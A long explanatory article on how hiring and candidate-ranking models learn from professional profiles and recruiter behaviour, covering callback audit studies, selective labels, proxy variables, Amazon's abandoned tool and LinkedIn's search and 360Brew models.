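# How models trained on professional profiles learn and reproduce hiring judgments

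## What hiring models do, and the human record they learn from

Hiring software searches for, ranks and scores job candidates, usually before anyone at the employer has looked at them. Much of it now uses machine learning, which finds patterns in examples instead of following a programmer's rules for what makes a good candidate. The examples are mostly records of people's careers and of how recruiters responded to them. The main record is the professional profile, such as a LinkedIn profile, which is a structured public account of a person's jobs, employers, education, skills and connections. A screening model is any model that retrieves, ranks, scores or rejects candidates before a human decides.

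Employers turn to these tools largely because they receive so many applications. The average job posting draws more than 100 candidates, according to *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey of the field by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023). Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired* (2026). One company in the ICO's *Key findings* receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places.

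### One vacancy, step by step

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment AI, uses the example of a fictional employer that wants a senior retrieval engineer, someone who builds search systems. The example separates steps that are often combined into a single "match score".

The software first turns the hiring manager's request into a list of requirements. For example, experience running search systems in production might be a must, multilingual work a plus, and the location unclear. If the software treats a plus or an ambiguity as a hard requirement, it will exclude people the employer would gladly have met.

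Retrieval searches the whole database of profiles for people who match the requirements and returns a pool small enough to examine. Keyword search is good at finding exact credentials and rare technologies, while search by meaning also finds people who describe the same work in other words. Someone with an unusual job title, or a résumé that the software misread, may never enter the pool, and no later step can add them.

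Filters then cut the pool by fixed rules. The ICO saw employers rule out applicants with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether they have the right to work in the UK. Zhao and Wei propose keeping a missing answer as "unknown" until there is evidence, so that it does not count against the applicant.

Ranking puts the remaining people in order. The order depends on what the designers chose to optimise, which might be fit with the stated requirements or the chance that a candidate will reply. Large platforms run several rankers in sequence, using fast ones to narrow down a large number of profiles and slower ones to rank those that remain.

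A scoring model takes one candidate's résumé and the job's requirements and returns a number, a yes or no, or a finding on each requirement. Some employers also score games, written answers and interview transcripts. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language-model screeners, proposes a design that stores each assessment with any stated reasons and the screening rules in force, so that a reviewer can check it.

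Finally, a recruiter receives the list and the scores and decides whom to invite. But the ICO concluded that many employers using automated recruitment probably rely on decisions in which no human plays a meaningful part. The conflict between speed and real review was sharpest when employers rejected people. Even careful reviewers have to start somewhere on the list. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023), which draws on shadowing human-resources officers at one company, examines how the order of candidates on the screen may influence whom an officer picks.

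Each of these decisions also produces data, and Fabris and colleagues describe the resulting feedback loop. A dismissal shortens an employee's recorded tenure, and the models used to find the next candidate are often trained to predict tenure.

### Three kinds of model

Quite different models can do this work, and people often confuse them.

A platform's ranker learns from the platform's records. On LinkedIn Recruiter, a search product for employers, a recruiter types a query, gets a ranked list of members and may message some of them. *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (2018) counts a result as a success when the candidate received a message and replied positively. That target combines the recruiter's interest with the candidate's, but doesn't measure how well the candidate would do the job.

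An employer-fitted model learns from one organisation's past applications. *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* (2023) describes the standard set-up. Each training example contains a résumé, a job posting and a label for the recruitment result, and the model learns to estimate how well a new résumé and posting match. *Person-Job Fit* (2018) did this with past applications to a technology company in China. The model is trained to treat past outcomes as correct, so if the company's recruiters misjudged an applicant, it learns that mistake too.

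A general language model, the technology behind chatbots, can judge candidates without being trained specifically on hiring records. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave such models a job posting and a candidate's profile, and told them to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone screen. Any standards reflected in the answers came from the models' general training and the wording of the instruction.

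Evidence about one of these kinds of model does not carry over to another. Anyone with an account can test a general language model thousands of times in an afternoon, which is partly why most of the published evidence is about such models. A platform's ranker or an employer's private model is much harder for outsiders to access. Products also combine different kinds of model. Zhao and Wei describe industrial systems in which a large language model extracts the requirements and a smaller ranker handles the live requests.

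Most of these models use deep learning, in which data passes through layers of simple connected units. When the output is wrong, training adjusts the strength of the connections, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for a particular task, such as résumés with known outcomes. Post-training, which can include fine-tuning, shapes how a pretrained model answers, for example by training it against biased answers.

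An embedding represents a text or profile as a list of numbers, chosen so that similar items lie close together. *Person-Job Fit* places postings and résumés in a shared space and measures the distances between them. Applicants and recruiters often use different words for the same skill. De Ruijt and Bhulai (2021) point out in *Job Recommender Systems* that descriptions of the same skill can therefore end up far apart, and that many systems based on text similarity neglect this problem.

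De Ruijt and Bhulai trace job recommenders back to before the World Wide Web, starting with a service on the Minitel terminal network that compared the words of a résumé with a fixed list of occupations. In 2006 Malinowski and colleagues proposed a two-sided recommender, which modelled the preferences of both candidates and recruiters. Platforms then accumulated clicks, applications and messages, and in the 2010s their rankers learned from that behaviour. Neural networks that match the text of a résumé to the text of a posting, such as *Person-Job Fit*, followed around 2018, and by 2019 and 2020 about half of the research papers on job recommenders used deep networks. From 2023, large language models were also used to rewrite résumés, extract requirements and reorder shortlists. The newest systems are recruiting agents, a term that Zhao and Wei reserve for software that keeps track of a case,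 uses tools such as web search and chooses its next step based on what it finds. *xbench* (2025) tests agents on headhunting tasks, on the grounds that gathering information takes over half of a recruiter's time. TalentScout, the agent in *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026), asks the recruiter clarifying questions before it searches, then checks each person it finds against the answers. Many of the newer systems still use keyword search and hard filters.

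### What a hiring judgment contains

A hiring judgment is a claim about who deserves an interview. It combines a factual prediction, such as that an applicant would stay for at least two years, with a choice about values, such as that two steady years are worth more to the employer than one brilliant one. An employer who hires the applicant will find out whether the prediction was right, but no amount of data will settle how to weigh steadiness against brilliance.

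A model's score combines the two. A developer who trains a model to predict tenure has already decided that tenure is what matters, and the model's accuracy doesn't show that the decision was right. Familiar hiring criteria also combine them. Fabris and colleagues list "cultural fit" and a preference for prestigious universities among the factors that bias hiring data against some groups. A recruiter could defend either as a way to predict performance, but hiring for cultural fit can keep a workforce uniform, and the accomplishments associated with the preference for prestige correlate with family background.

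### The human baseline

Platform rankers and employer-fitted models learn from human decisions, and general language models learn from text that people wrote, so how people make hiring decisions affects what these models learn. Economists have measured one part of those decisions unusually well: how employers respond to the race that a name suggests.

Researchers cannot answer the question from employment statistics, because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not. In an older approach, researchers sent matched pairs of trained actors to job interviews, but no two actors are exactly alike, and the actors knew the purpose of the study. In a paired audit, researchers instead use pairs of paper applications that differ in a single signal, usually the name, and compare the decisions. The callback gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the rates at which two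 groups are advanced.

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002 for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. They took real résumés posted online, removed the names, used each city's résumés in the other city, and sorted them into a stronger and a weaker group. They drew new names from Massachusetts birth records and dropped those, such as Maurice and Jerome, that people in a Chicago street survey did not readily link to the intended race. They answered most advertisements with two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly assigned a Black-sounding name to one résumé in each pair.

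Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, applied the method to 108 large firms that together employed roughly 15 million workers. They sampled up to 125 entry-level openings per firm, each in a different county, and sent up to eight applications to each. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and randomly varied sex, age and several other signals. The main outcome was whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

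| | Bertrand and Mullainathan | Kline and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 4,870 | 83,643 |
| Openings | more than 1,300 | 11,114 |
| Contact rate, white names | 9.65% | 25.1% |
| Contact rate, Black names | 6.45% | 23.0% |
| Callback gap | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Gap as a share of the Black rate | 50% | 9% |

The last two rows show why a callback gap needs its base rate beside it. In points the studies are fairly close. In relative terms they are far apart, mainly because Kline and colleagues' applicants heard back so much more often. (Gao and colleagues give the later study's gap as 1.6 points, which they describe as the figure within employers and occupations; the paper's own headline is 2.1.)

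In these field experiments, the applications in a pair differed in more than the name, since an employer would notice a duplicate. Random assignment made the two groups alike on average. A researcher testing a language model can submit the same profile twice with only the name changed, because separate queries need not share memory. Suppose that, out of *N* such pairs, only the white-named profile advances in *b* pairs and only the Black-named profile advances in *c* pairs. The callback gap is then 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *N*. Pairs in which both profiles get the same answer add nothing to the difference, so the researcher tests only whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance would allow.

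Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that a better résumé helped white-named applicants more. Moving from the weaker to the stronger group of résumés raised their callback rate by 2.3 percentage points, against 0.5 points for Black-named applicants, an increase statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers instead sorted résumés by the callback rate predicted from their contents, the gains were 6.4 points for white-named applicants and 3.2 points for Black-named applicants. It is therefore too strong to claim that credentials did nothing for Black applicants, but they gained less under both measures. A model trained on such decisions could learn to start Black applicants at a lower score and also give them less credit for the same credentials.

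Employers also differ in how much they discriminate. Kline and colleagues estimate that the fifth of firms with the most racial discrimination accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. They identify 23 firms as discriminating against Black names, and expect about one of the 23 to be a false positive. The average gender gap was close to zero, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women. A model trained on one firm's decisions could therefore learn a clear gender preference, even though records pooled across all 108 firms might show little gender preference.

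Some of the firms may have been using screening software, so this may not be a purely human baseline. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little with the outside company that ran a firm's hiring website, which suggests that screening algorithms were not the main source of the differences between firms. Firms that contacted applicants from more centralised phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps, so how a company organises its recruiting may matter more.

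Both experiments measured whether employers contacted applicants, not who got the job or what it paid. Kline and colleagues applied only for entry-level jobs, and Bertrand and Mullainathan noted that relying on newspaper advertisements left out hiring through social networks. Neither study covers experienced professionals whom recruiters find through profile searches, without an application.

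## What profiles and recruiters' choices teach a model

When a platform's ranking model trains on records of these searches, it gets each person's profile and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to predict, such as whether a recruiter messaged the person. People's ideas of what a good candidate looks like influence both the profile and the label.

### Who has a profile, and what goes into it

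Professional profiles cover only people who chose to make one. LinkedIn's *Gender Equity in the Workplace* warns that the company's data depend on how members choose to use the platform, which varies by profession and culture. *Gender Gaps in Online Social Connectivity, Promotion and Relocation Reports on LinkedIn* (2023) used aggregate data on almost 10 million members working in IT in the UK and US. Fewer of them were women than men. The women were less likely to have connections to Big Tech companies but more likely to have reported a recent promotion, perhaps because high-achieving women are more likely to join. If so, a model that compares men and women on the platform is not comparing typical members of either group.

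Members also choose what to say about themselves. Altenburger, De and colleagues (2017), in *Are There Gender Differences in Professional Self-Promotion?*, studied US LinkedIn members who listed a recent or forthcoming MBA from a top-ranked business school. They matched women with men from the same school with a similar location, industry, graduation year and length of earlier work experience, then looked at which parts of the profile each person had filled in.

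Women were generally less likely than men to have written a Summary, the open text box near the top of the profile. At Dartmouth, the odds that a woman had one were 0.53 times the odds for a man, so if 60% of the men had a Summary, about 44% of the women did. At several schools, women were also less likely to describe their jobs. Men and women were equally likely to list an honour, which takes no prose. Most members who used the Skills field listed many skills, but women listed fewer than men at six of the nine schools, for example 16.3 against 17.4 at Harvard and 19.8 against 21.9 at Berkeley.

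These are associations among graduates of elite schools, whose gender LinkedIn had guessed. But the graduates had similar careers, so a model that rewards long skill lists or a written Summary would be rewarding how people tend to describe themselves. Leaving out a skill can also keep someone out of a keyword search. LinkedIn's analysis of 141 million US profiles, as Quartz reported it, also found that women listed 11% fewer skills than men, and that men often removed junior roles so that their senior ones stood out. Profiles also differ in what other people write on them. WorkLife's *Tackling hiring bias* (2024) describes an analysis by the data company Revelio Labs, in which men's profiles were more likely to carry recommendations from former bosses or colleagues. Those recommendations often praised men's hard skills and women's soft skills.

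The jobs on a profile raise a different problem because they reflect opportunity as well as ability. A job at a famous bank shows that a person was, or at least seemed, good enough for the bank, but also that the bank gave them a chance. An equally able person who never heard about the opening, or whom the bank turned down, has a weaker profile. Zhao and Wei point out that when models learn to predict a person's next job from public career histories, the recorded moves depend on the openings people came across and leave out good matches that never happened. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) makes a related assumption, that résumés can understate the ability of people who had little access to professional training. It models the effects of this gap but does not measure it.

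Predicting professional success from profiles can easily become circular when an input is calculated from the outcome. In *LinkedIn Profile Characteristics and Professional Success Indicators*, Fredrick Eneye, Malla and Paudel (2025) trained models on 62,706 profiles to predict how many promotions people had received. The models accounted for more than 97% of the variation. Their most important input was a "career progression rate", which the researchers had calculated by dividing the number of promotions by time in work, followed by time in the current job and total experience. The models had mostly learned to reverse that calculation. When the researchers defined success as follower count instead, the top input was a "beauty score". About 76% of the original profiles belonged to men and 76% to white people, which the researchers tried to correct by resampling. Resampling can balance the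 group sizes, but it cannot add the promotions that people in the smaller groups would have received with the same chances.

### A label mixes several people's decisions

Some matching software is explicitly designed to copy human judgment. *A Novel Approach for Learning How to Automatically Match Job Offers* (Martinez-Gil, Paoletti and Pichler, 2016) describes a system that adds up penalties for the changes needed to turn a candidate's profile into the one the employer asked for. Each missing skill adds a penalty, and skills nobody requested may add one too. The system adjusts these penalties until its rankings of past candidates agree with an expert's. If the expert ranks overqualified candidates lower, believing that they get bored, ask for more money and leave, the system will learn to penalise extra skills.

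Platforms usually learn from behaviour instead. An engagement label is a training target taken from what users did, such as a recruiter's click or the positive replies that LinkedIn has used. It looks more objective than an expert's ranking, but several separate events have to happen before a recruiter contacts someone:

P(contacted) = P(shown) × P(opened | shown) × P(contacted | opened)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each probability depends on the profile and on the search. The first factor is exposure, which the platform's existing ranker largely controls. The second and third contain the recruiter's preferences together with the recruiter's guess about whether the person can do the job. Actual qualification appears nowhere on its own. A label that records hires needs more factors:

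P(hired) = P(contacted) × P(replies | contacted) × P(hired | replies)

A hire also reflects the candidate's wishes and something the employer learned from an interview. But hires are much rarer than clicks and come later, which makes it tempting to train on clicks instead.

When the whole product is low, we can't tell which factor was low. Zhao and Wei note the same ambiguity on the candidate's side, where a missing application can mean that the person never saw the job, did not want it, expected to fail or was a poor match. They argue for estimating willingness and qualification as separate probabilities, which at least stops a model from treating people who did not apply as unqualified.

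LinkedIn found that recruiters were 13% less likely to look at a woman's profile, but about equally likely to write to men and women once they had looked (World Economic Forum, 2019). Suppose that a platform shows men and women equally often, and that recruiters open 20% of the men's profiles and contact a quarter of the people whose profiles they open. The contact rate is then 5% for men and, with 13% fewer profiles opened, 4.35% for women. A model trained only on contacts would learn a lower success rate for women, although the whole difference arose before anyone had read their profiles. If the model then ranked women lower, recruiters would see fewer of them, and the next round of data would show a larger gap. It is unclear from the reported figures why recruiters opened fewer women's profiles, which could reflect what was in the search results as well as bias.

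### What recruiters did on a Swiss platform

Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler's 2021 study in *Nature* used click data of a kind that platforms normally keep private. The Swiss government gave them anonymised records from Job-Room, a recruitment platform with more than 150,000 jobseekers' profiles at any one time. Recruiters search it much as they search LinkedIn, and click a button to see a candidate's contact details. The records showed which candidates each recruiter saw, how long each profile stayed open and whether the recruiter clicked the button.

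The London School of Economics summary *Big data from online recruitment platforms show discrimination* (2021) reports that 43,352 recruiters made 452,729 searches during the ten months of 2017 covered by the records. The searches listed 17.4 million profiles, and the recruiters opened 3.4 million of them. The researchers used machine learning to compare jobseekers who appeared in the same list and were otherwise alike. They also linked the profiles to the unemployment register and found that each click on the contact button, though far short of a hire, raised a person's chance of finding a job within three months by 2%.

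On average, recruiters were 6.5% less likely to contact immigrants than Swiss jobseekers with the same characteristics. The difference was largest for people from the Balkans, Africa, the Middle East and Asia, and reached 19% for some groups. These are relative differences, so they can't be compared directly with the callback gaps in the American experiments, which are in percentage points. A "typically" foreign jobseeker had not only a foreign-sounding name but also a foreign nationality and a language from the country of origin, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *How recruiters discriminate on employment websites*.

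Gender made no difference on average, but, as among the American firms, the average hid opposite effects. Recruiters were 7% less likely to contact women than men in the five occupations with the fewest women, and 13% more likely in the five with the most. A ranker trained separately for each occupation would learn both preferences and steer men and women towards jobs where their own sex already predominates.

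Recruiters went through profiles faster just before noon and between five and six in the evening, and the penalty for foreign origin was up to 20% higher during those hours. Hangartner and colleagues think that unconscious stereotypes have more influence when people are tired or want to go home. Clicks from those hours count as much as any others in training data unless someone decides to weight them differently.

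The study observed real recruiters without using fictitious applications, but it could not assign origin at random. Its estimates depend on the researchers having accounted for everything else in the profiles that recruiters reacted to. Management jobs are also under-represented on Job-Room, so the estimates may not apply to the senior professionals whom recruiters look for on LinkedIn.

### Outcomes exist only for the people someone chose

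Training a model on results, such as who passed the interviews or did well in the job, instead of on recruiters' clicks may not avoid these problems, because those results exist only for the people whom a recruiter let through. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant.

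*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) states the difference in symbols. Let *X* be the information the model has about a person, *Y* the outcome and *D* the earlier human decision, with *D* = 1 for the people who were selected. The employer wants to know P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the chance that a person with these characteristics would succeed, but the data supply P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance of success for such a person whom a human had already picked.

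Applicants a firm interviews can perform better or worse than similar applicants it doesn't interview. Suppose a firm interviews applicants without a degree only when a trusted employee vouches for them. Those few may do very well, and a model trained without the recommendations would become too optimistic about everyone else without a degree. If the firm never interviews such applicants, the model has no evidence about them and must extrapolate from graduates. Testing the model on the same records doesn't solve this. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data also come from the decision system that the new one is supposed to improve.

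Hiring data lacks outcomes for most applicants. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) has data on 799,000 external applicants for 3,608 postings. An average posting drew 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the initial screening, 7 got beyond the first interview and 2 received offers. So an employer can observe interview performance for about 15% of applicants and job performance for less than 1%.

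Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, show what can follow. They used 88,666 applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company, which rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone. Their standard model learned from past interviewees which applicants the firm would go on to hire, and kept updating as new outcomes came in. Under the firm's recruiters, 9.4% of the people interviewed were Black or Hispanic. The model would have cut that to 4.2%, though it would have interviewed more women than the recruiters did. (A version designed to try out candidates about whom it was uncertain raised the Black and Hispanic share instead.)

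Yet the model was much better than the recruiters at choosing people the firm would hire. The researchers estimate that the firm would have hired 32% of the people the model chose for interview, against 10% of those the recruiters chose. To correct for selective labels, they gave more weight to interviewees who resembled the applicants the model chose. This works if recruiters did not use information missing from the data, which is plausible because they saw only a standardised online application. Among the people the firm interviewed, the recruiters' apparent enthusiasm for an applicant was almost unrelated to whether the firm hired that person.

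That is an argument for training on outcomes instead of recruiters' choices. *Decision Traces* (2026) offers another, citing evidence from the economist Bo Cowgill that algorithmic screening can reduce bias compared with human judgment. But in Li and colleagues' main results, "quality" means that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted. The hiring team graded candidates on cultural fit, among other things, before making offers, so the label still reflected the firm's taste, but at the last interview instead of the first screening. The researchers had performance ratings for only a small group of hires.

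Retraining on new data does not necessarily correct such a model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy case in which a model accepts only people with one characteristic, and everyone it accepts succeeds. Because no one without the characteristic is accepted, the new data can't include a counterexample. Each round of data therefore seems to confirm the rule, and retraining pushes the weight on that characteristic as high as the designers allow.

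### Amazon's abandoned model

The best-known case of a hiring model learning from a skewed record comes from a single Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). Dastin spoke to five anonymous sources familiar with the project. They said Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh and began building the software in 2014. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars.

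Amazon trained its recruiting system on résumés it had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the system rated men and women unequally for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to make them neutral towards these terms, but could not be sure that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017.

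Another reason, besides bias, was that the models often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and their results were close to random.

Accounts differ on whether the tool affected anyone's chances. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not deny that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin gives no figure for how much the word "women's" lowered a score.

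More fundamentally, the report does not identify the label the models were trained on. If they learned from who got hired, they may have copied recruiters' preference for men. If they scored people by their resemblance to past applicants, the word "women's" would have counted as unusual even if every recruiter had been fair. The published facts fit either explanation, so the case does not prove that a model inherited biased hiring decisions, although people often cite it as proof.

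### A small difference and a strict cutoff

A model can change who gets an interview through a bias much subtler than a penalty for one word. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally able, but a model has learned to score group B slightly lower than group A. Both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, but B's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. This difference is hard to see, because a randomly chosen applicant from group A would outscore a randomly chosen applicant from group B only 56% of the time.

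On a bell curve, a cutoff that admits the top 5% of group A is 1.645 standard deviations above A's average and 1.845 above B's. About 3.3% of group B scores that high. Out of 1,000 applicants from each group, 50 from A and about 33 from B get through, a ratio of 0.65.

| Share of group A admitted | Share of group B admitted | Ratio of B to A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 |
| 20% | 14.9% | 0.74 |
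| 5% | 3.3% | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.58 |

The model and the applicants are the same in every row. The ratio worsens because a bell curve thins out quickly towards its end, so the same small shift in scores removes a larger fraction of the people above a high cutoff. Real scores need not follow a bell curve, and the 0.2 is only an illustration. But the 5% row is realistic, since the company that Li and colleagues studied rejected 95% of its applicants at the first step. The same scoring error would matter far less at an employer that interviewed half of its applicants.

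### Why deleting the name is not enough

*Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment*, a review of how to audit hiring software, argues that removing names and genders before training is an insufficient remedy, because other details in a résumé can reveal what was removed. A permitted feature, such as a college or a club, that reveals a protected trait is called a proxy.

Suppose recruiters contact 10% of men and 8% of equally qualified women. The recruiters ignore club membership, but 90% of the members of one club are women, compared with 45% of everyone else. A developer deletes names and genders and trains a model to predict contact. The contact rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 10% = 8.2% among club members and 0.45 × 8% + 0.55 × 10% = 9.1% among other people. The model therefore learns to score club members lower, even though membership did not influence the recruiters. Men in the club are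 now disadvantaged too, while women outside it do somewhat better than they did with the recruiters. With more proxies, the model can distinguish men from women more reliably, and its predictions move back towards the original 10% and 8%.

Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025), in *Study of the influence of a biased database*, tested how biased training data affects a model's choices. They used a simulation in which they knew who the best candidate was. Each vacancy had five candidates. Five variables described a candidate's ability, five were grounds for discrimination, and five were proxies whose correlation with those grounds the researchers could set. They trained five standard types of model on 5,000 vacancies and checked how often each picked the best candidate for new ones. After training on fair decisions, most were right about 97% of the time. In the worst cases, biased training data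 reduced that to about 55%, compared with 20% for a random pick.

Removing the discriminatory variables helped a lot when the proxies were weak. With a correlation of 0.2 and the heaviest bias, models trained on the anonymised data did about 25% better on average. With a correlation of 0.8, the anonymised and full data gave almost the same results. Wang and colleagues could see why from the weights in the simplest model, a logistic regression. It gave the proxies little weight when the discriminatory variables were available, and more once those variables were removed. The researchers consider a correlation as high as 0.8 very rare for a single variable.

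The length of a skills list is a weak clue to someone's gender, judging by the Harvard averages of 16.3 and 17.4. A missing Summary and frequent use of the word "executed" are also weak clues. But a model can combine all of these with colleges, clubs and career breaks. A developer can check whether deleting names has hidden gender by training a second model to guess it from the rest of the profile.

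## How LinkedIn trains models on members' profiles and actions

LinkedIn is the best documented professional network because its engineers publish papers about their search systems. The papers cover several easily confused products. Recruiter is the paid search tool for employers, People Search is the ordinary tool members use to find other people, and Job Search is for finding jobs.

### Recruiter search in 2018

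In 2018, LinkedIn Recruiter applied a recruiter's hard filters to more than 500 million members, then ranked the few thousand who remained with a model made of many small decision trees. A recruiter could view a profile, bookmark it, save it to a hiring project or send the person a message, called an InMail. *Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* lists these actions as signs of increasing interest, but only people who accepted an InMail counted as positive examples in training. Everyone else on the results page was a negative example, including people the recruiter had saved for later.

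The usual reason for not training on job offers, given in *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn* (Geyik, Guo and colleagues, 2018), is that the data may be missing or come too late.

Because the label is two-sided, a candidate's score is the chance that a recruiter messages them multiplied by the chance that they accept. Suppose recruiters would message one candidate 30% of the time and that candidate accepts 20% of messages, for a score of 6%. Another candidate, whom recruiters would message 15% of the time, accepts 50% of messages and scores 7.5%. The second candidate ranks higher, although recruiters are twice as likely to message the first.

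A two-sided label therefore favours people who are open to moving and answer their messages. This saves recruiters time, and it means the label reflects more than recruiters' tastes. But whether someone replies also depends on how happy they are in their current job and how often they check LinkedIn. When the engineers evaluated their models, they counted only acceptances within three days, which works against someone who logs in once a week.

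LinkedIn did correct for one distortion, recruiters' tendency to pick people near the top of a list. For a small part of its traffic, the company randomly shuffled the top 100 results and trained its experimental models on those searches. This gave everyone in the top 100 a fair chance of being noticed, but people the existing system had ranked lower still had no chance.

Norms could also enter through the way the engineers represented careers as numbers. They drew a graph in which each point is a company and the strength of each link is the number of members who have worked at both companies. They then gave every company an embedding *u*, and adjusted the embeddings so that the modelled probability of a link between companies *i* and *j* matched the graph:

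P(*i*, *j*) ∝ 1 / (1 + exp(−*u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ))

The right-hand side grows as the two embeddings point in more similar directions, so companies that share many former employees end up close together. If a recruiter's query mentions one company, people from companies with similar embeddings look like good matches. When a few firms mostly hire from one another, their embeddings become similar without anyone having to label those firms as prestigious.

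The same method works for skills, titles and schools, and the engineers used skills and titles in their offline tests. In a live test, the new feature raised the overall rate of accepted messages by 3%, which was not statistically significant. LinkedIn also adjusted the gender mix of Recruiter results after scoring, which did not change the model's learned scores.

### 360Brew, one model for many predictions

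LinkedIn's engineers decided in 2018 against using a neural network for the whole ranking. Their best network raised precision among the top 25 results by 1.72%, too little to justify the engineering effort. By 2025, LinkedIn was testing whether a much larger network could replace many separate rankers. *360Brew* (Sanjabi and Firooz, 2025) describes a model with 150 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On past data, it matched or beat LinkedIn's live models at more than 30 prediction tasks, but the paper calls it a "pre-production" model.

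The team started with Mixtral 8x22B, an openly available language model pretrained on general text, and continued training it on LinkedIn records written out as sentences. The records covered three to six months of activity by about 45 million members, including job applications, search clicks and connections, as well as profiles, posts and job descriptions. Sanjabi and Firooz write in their abstract that the data came from outside the European Union, and in their data section that it came from the United States and was mostly in English.

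360Brew learns to approximate this joint probability:

P(*m*, (*e*₁, *i*₁), (*e*₂, *i*₂), …, (*e*_T, *i*_T))

Here *m* is the text of a member's profile. Each *e* is something the member came across, such as a job or a post, and the *i* beside it is what the member did about it. A ranker needs only one piece of this, the chance that the member will respond in a certain way to the newest item:

P(*i*_T | task, *m*, (*e*₁, *i*₁), …, (*e*_T−1, *i*_T−1), *e*_T)

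The "task" is an instruction in plain English. The model predicts the member's behaviour, and neither formula has a term for whether the member could do a job or would be happy in it.

Sanjabi and Firooz illustrate this with a fictional prompt about a software engineer at Google in Sunnyvale, California, who has applied for a job at Meta in New York and viewed one at AMD in Texas. The question is whether the engineer will apply for a similar job at Apple in Seattle, and the answer is yes. The model's instructions are to focus on skills, location and years of experience more than on other criteria, and to give 30% of the weight to the match between profile and job description and 70% to the member's past activity.

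Anyone with access to the prompt can read and change that instruction, which is an advantage over a norm hidden in billions of parameters. But a language model doesn't use "70%" as a coefficient in an equation. To find out how much the past activity counts, someone would have to change that activity and see how the prediction changes.

Other norms would be harder to see. The team chose a pretrained model, Mixtral, partly for its general knowledge of the internet, so 360Brew inherited whatever Mixtral had learned about careers from web text. Training on LinkedIn's records then added members' own habits. Suppose women in some occupation have tended not to apply for management jobs. A model trained to predict applications can learn to expect the same of the next woman with a similar profile, and if LinkedIn used it to recommend jobs, she would see fewer management openings. A long history of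 her own behaviour could override the group pattern, but with a short history the model has to rely more on her profile. 360Brew also had its largest advantage over LinkedIn's live models for members with few recorded actions, so they would probably be among the first to benefit from it and the most exposed to any group pattern it had learned.

The model was trained on data from Americans, but it did well on average when tested on members worldwide. Its predictions could still be worse in countries where careers follow a different course.

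### A written policy for what counts as relevant

LinkedIn's newer search system starts from a written definition of a good result. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system finds and ranks results by meaning in Job Search and People Search. People Search serves anyone looking for a former colleague, a sales contact or a mortgage adviser, so the findings below show what LinkedIn's general search ranks highly. They don't show how Recruiter ranks candidates, because Recruiter uses a different ranker.

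*SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn defines a relevant search result. Product staff write a policy for grading each result from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (great) on separate attributes, such as title, company and location. Fixed rules then combine these grades into one final grade, giving more weight to the attributes that LinkedIn thinks users care about most. This final grade, called a relevance label, measures how well the result fits the query under the policy and serves as a training target.

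The policy sets specific location rules for People Search. Someone inside the requested area gets a 4, someone in an adjacent suburb or on a well-known commuter route gets a 3, and someone in the same state or region gets a 2. The published rules have no grade for a person who lives far away but would gladly move. That omission makes sense in a general directory but would matter a good deal in hiring.

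Other choices look more like views about careers. In Job Search, the staff first graded seniority by counting the levels between the query and the job, but they often disagreed with one another. They then decided to consider the kind of role too, so for someone searching for "senior software engineer", a more senior engineering post is now a better match than a job managing engineers. They also concluded that jobseekers treat a step down as disqualifying, although some people want one. They replaced an early rule that compared job titles with one that compares responsibilities, since two people with the same title may do different work. That change should help people with unusual titles if they describe what they do.

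The staff also graded a few hundred example results themselves. A large language model, OpenAI's o3, applies the policy to new results, and Le and colleagues measured how often it agreed with the human grades. They used a version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = 1 − (average gap between the two graders' grades) / (average gap expected by chance)

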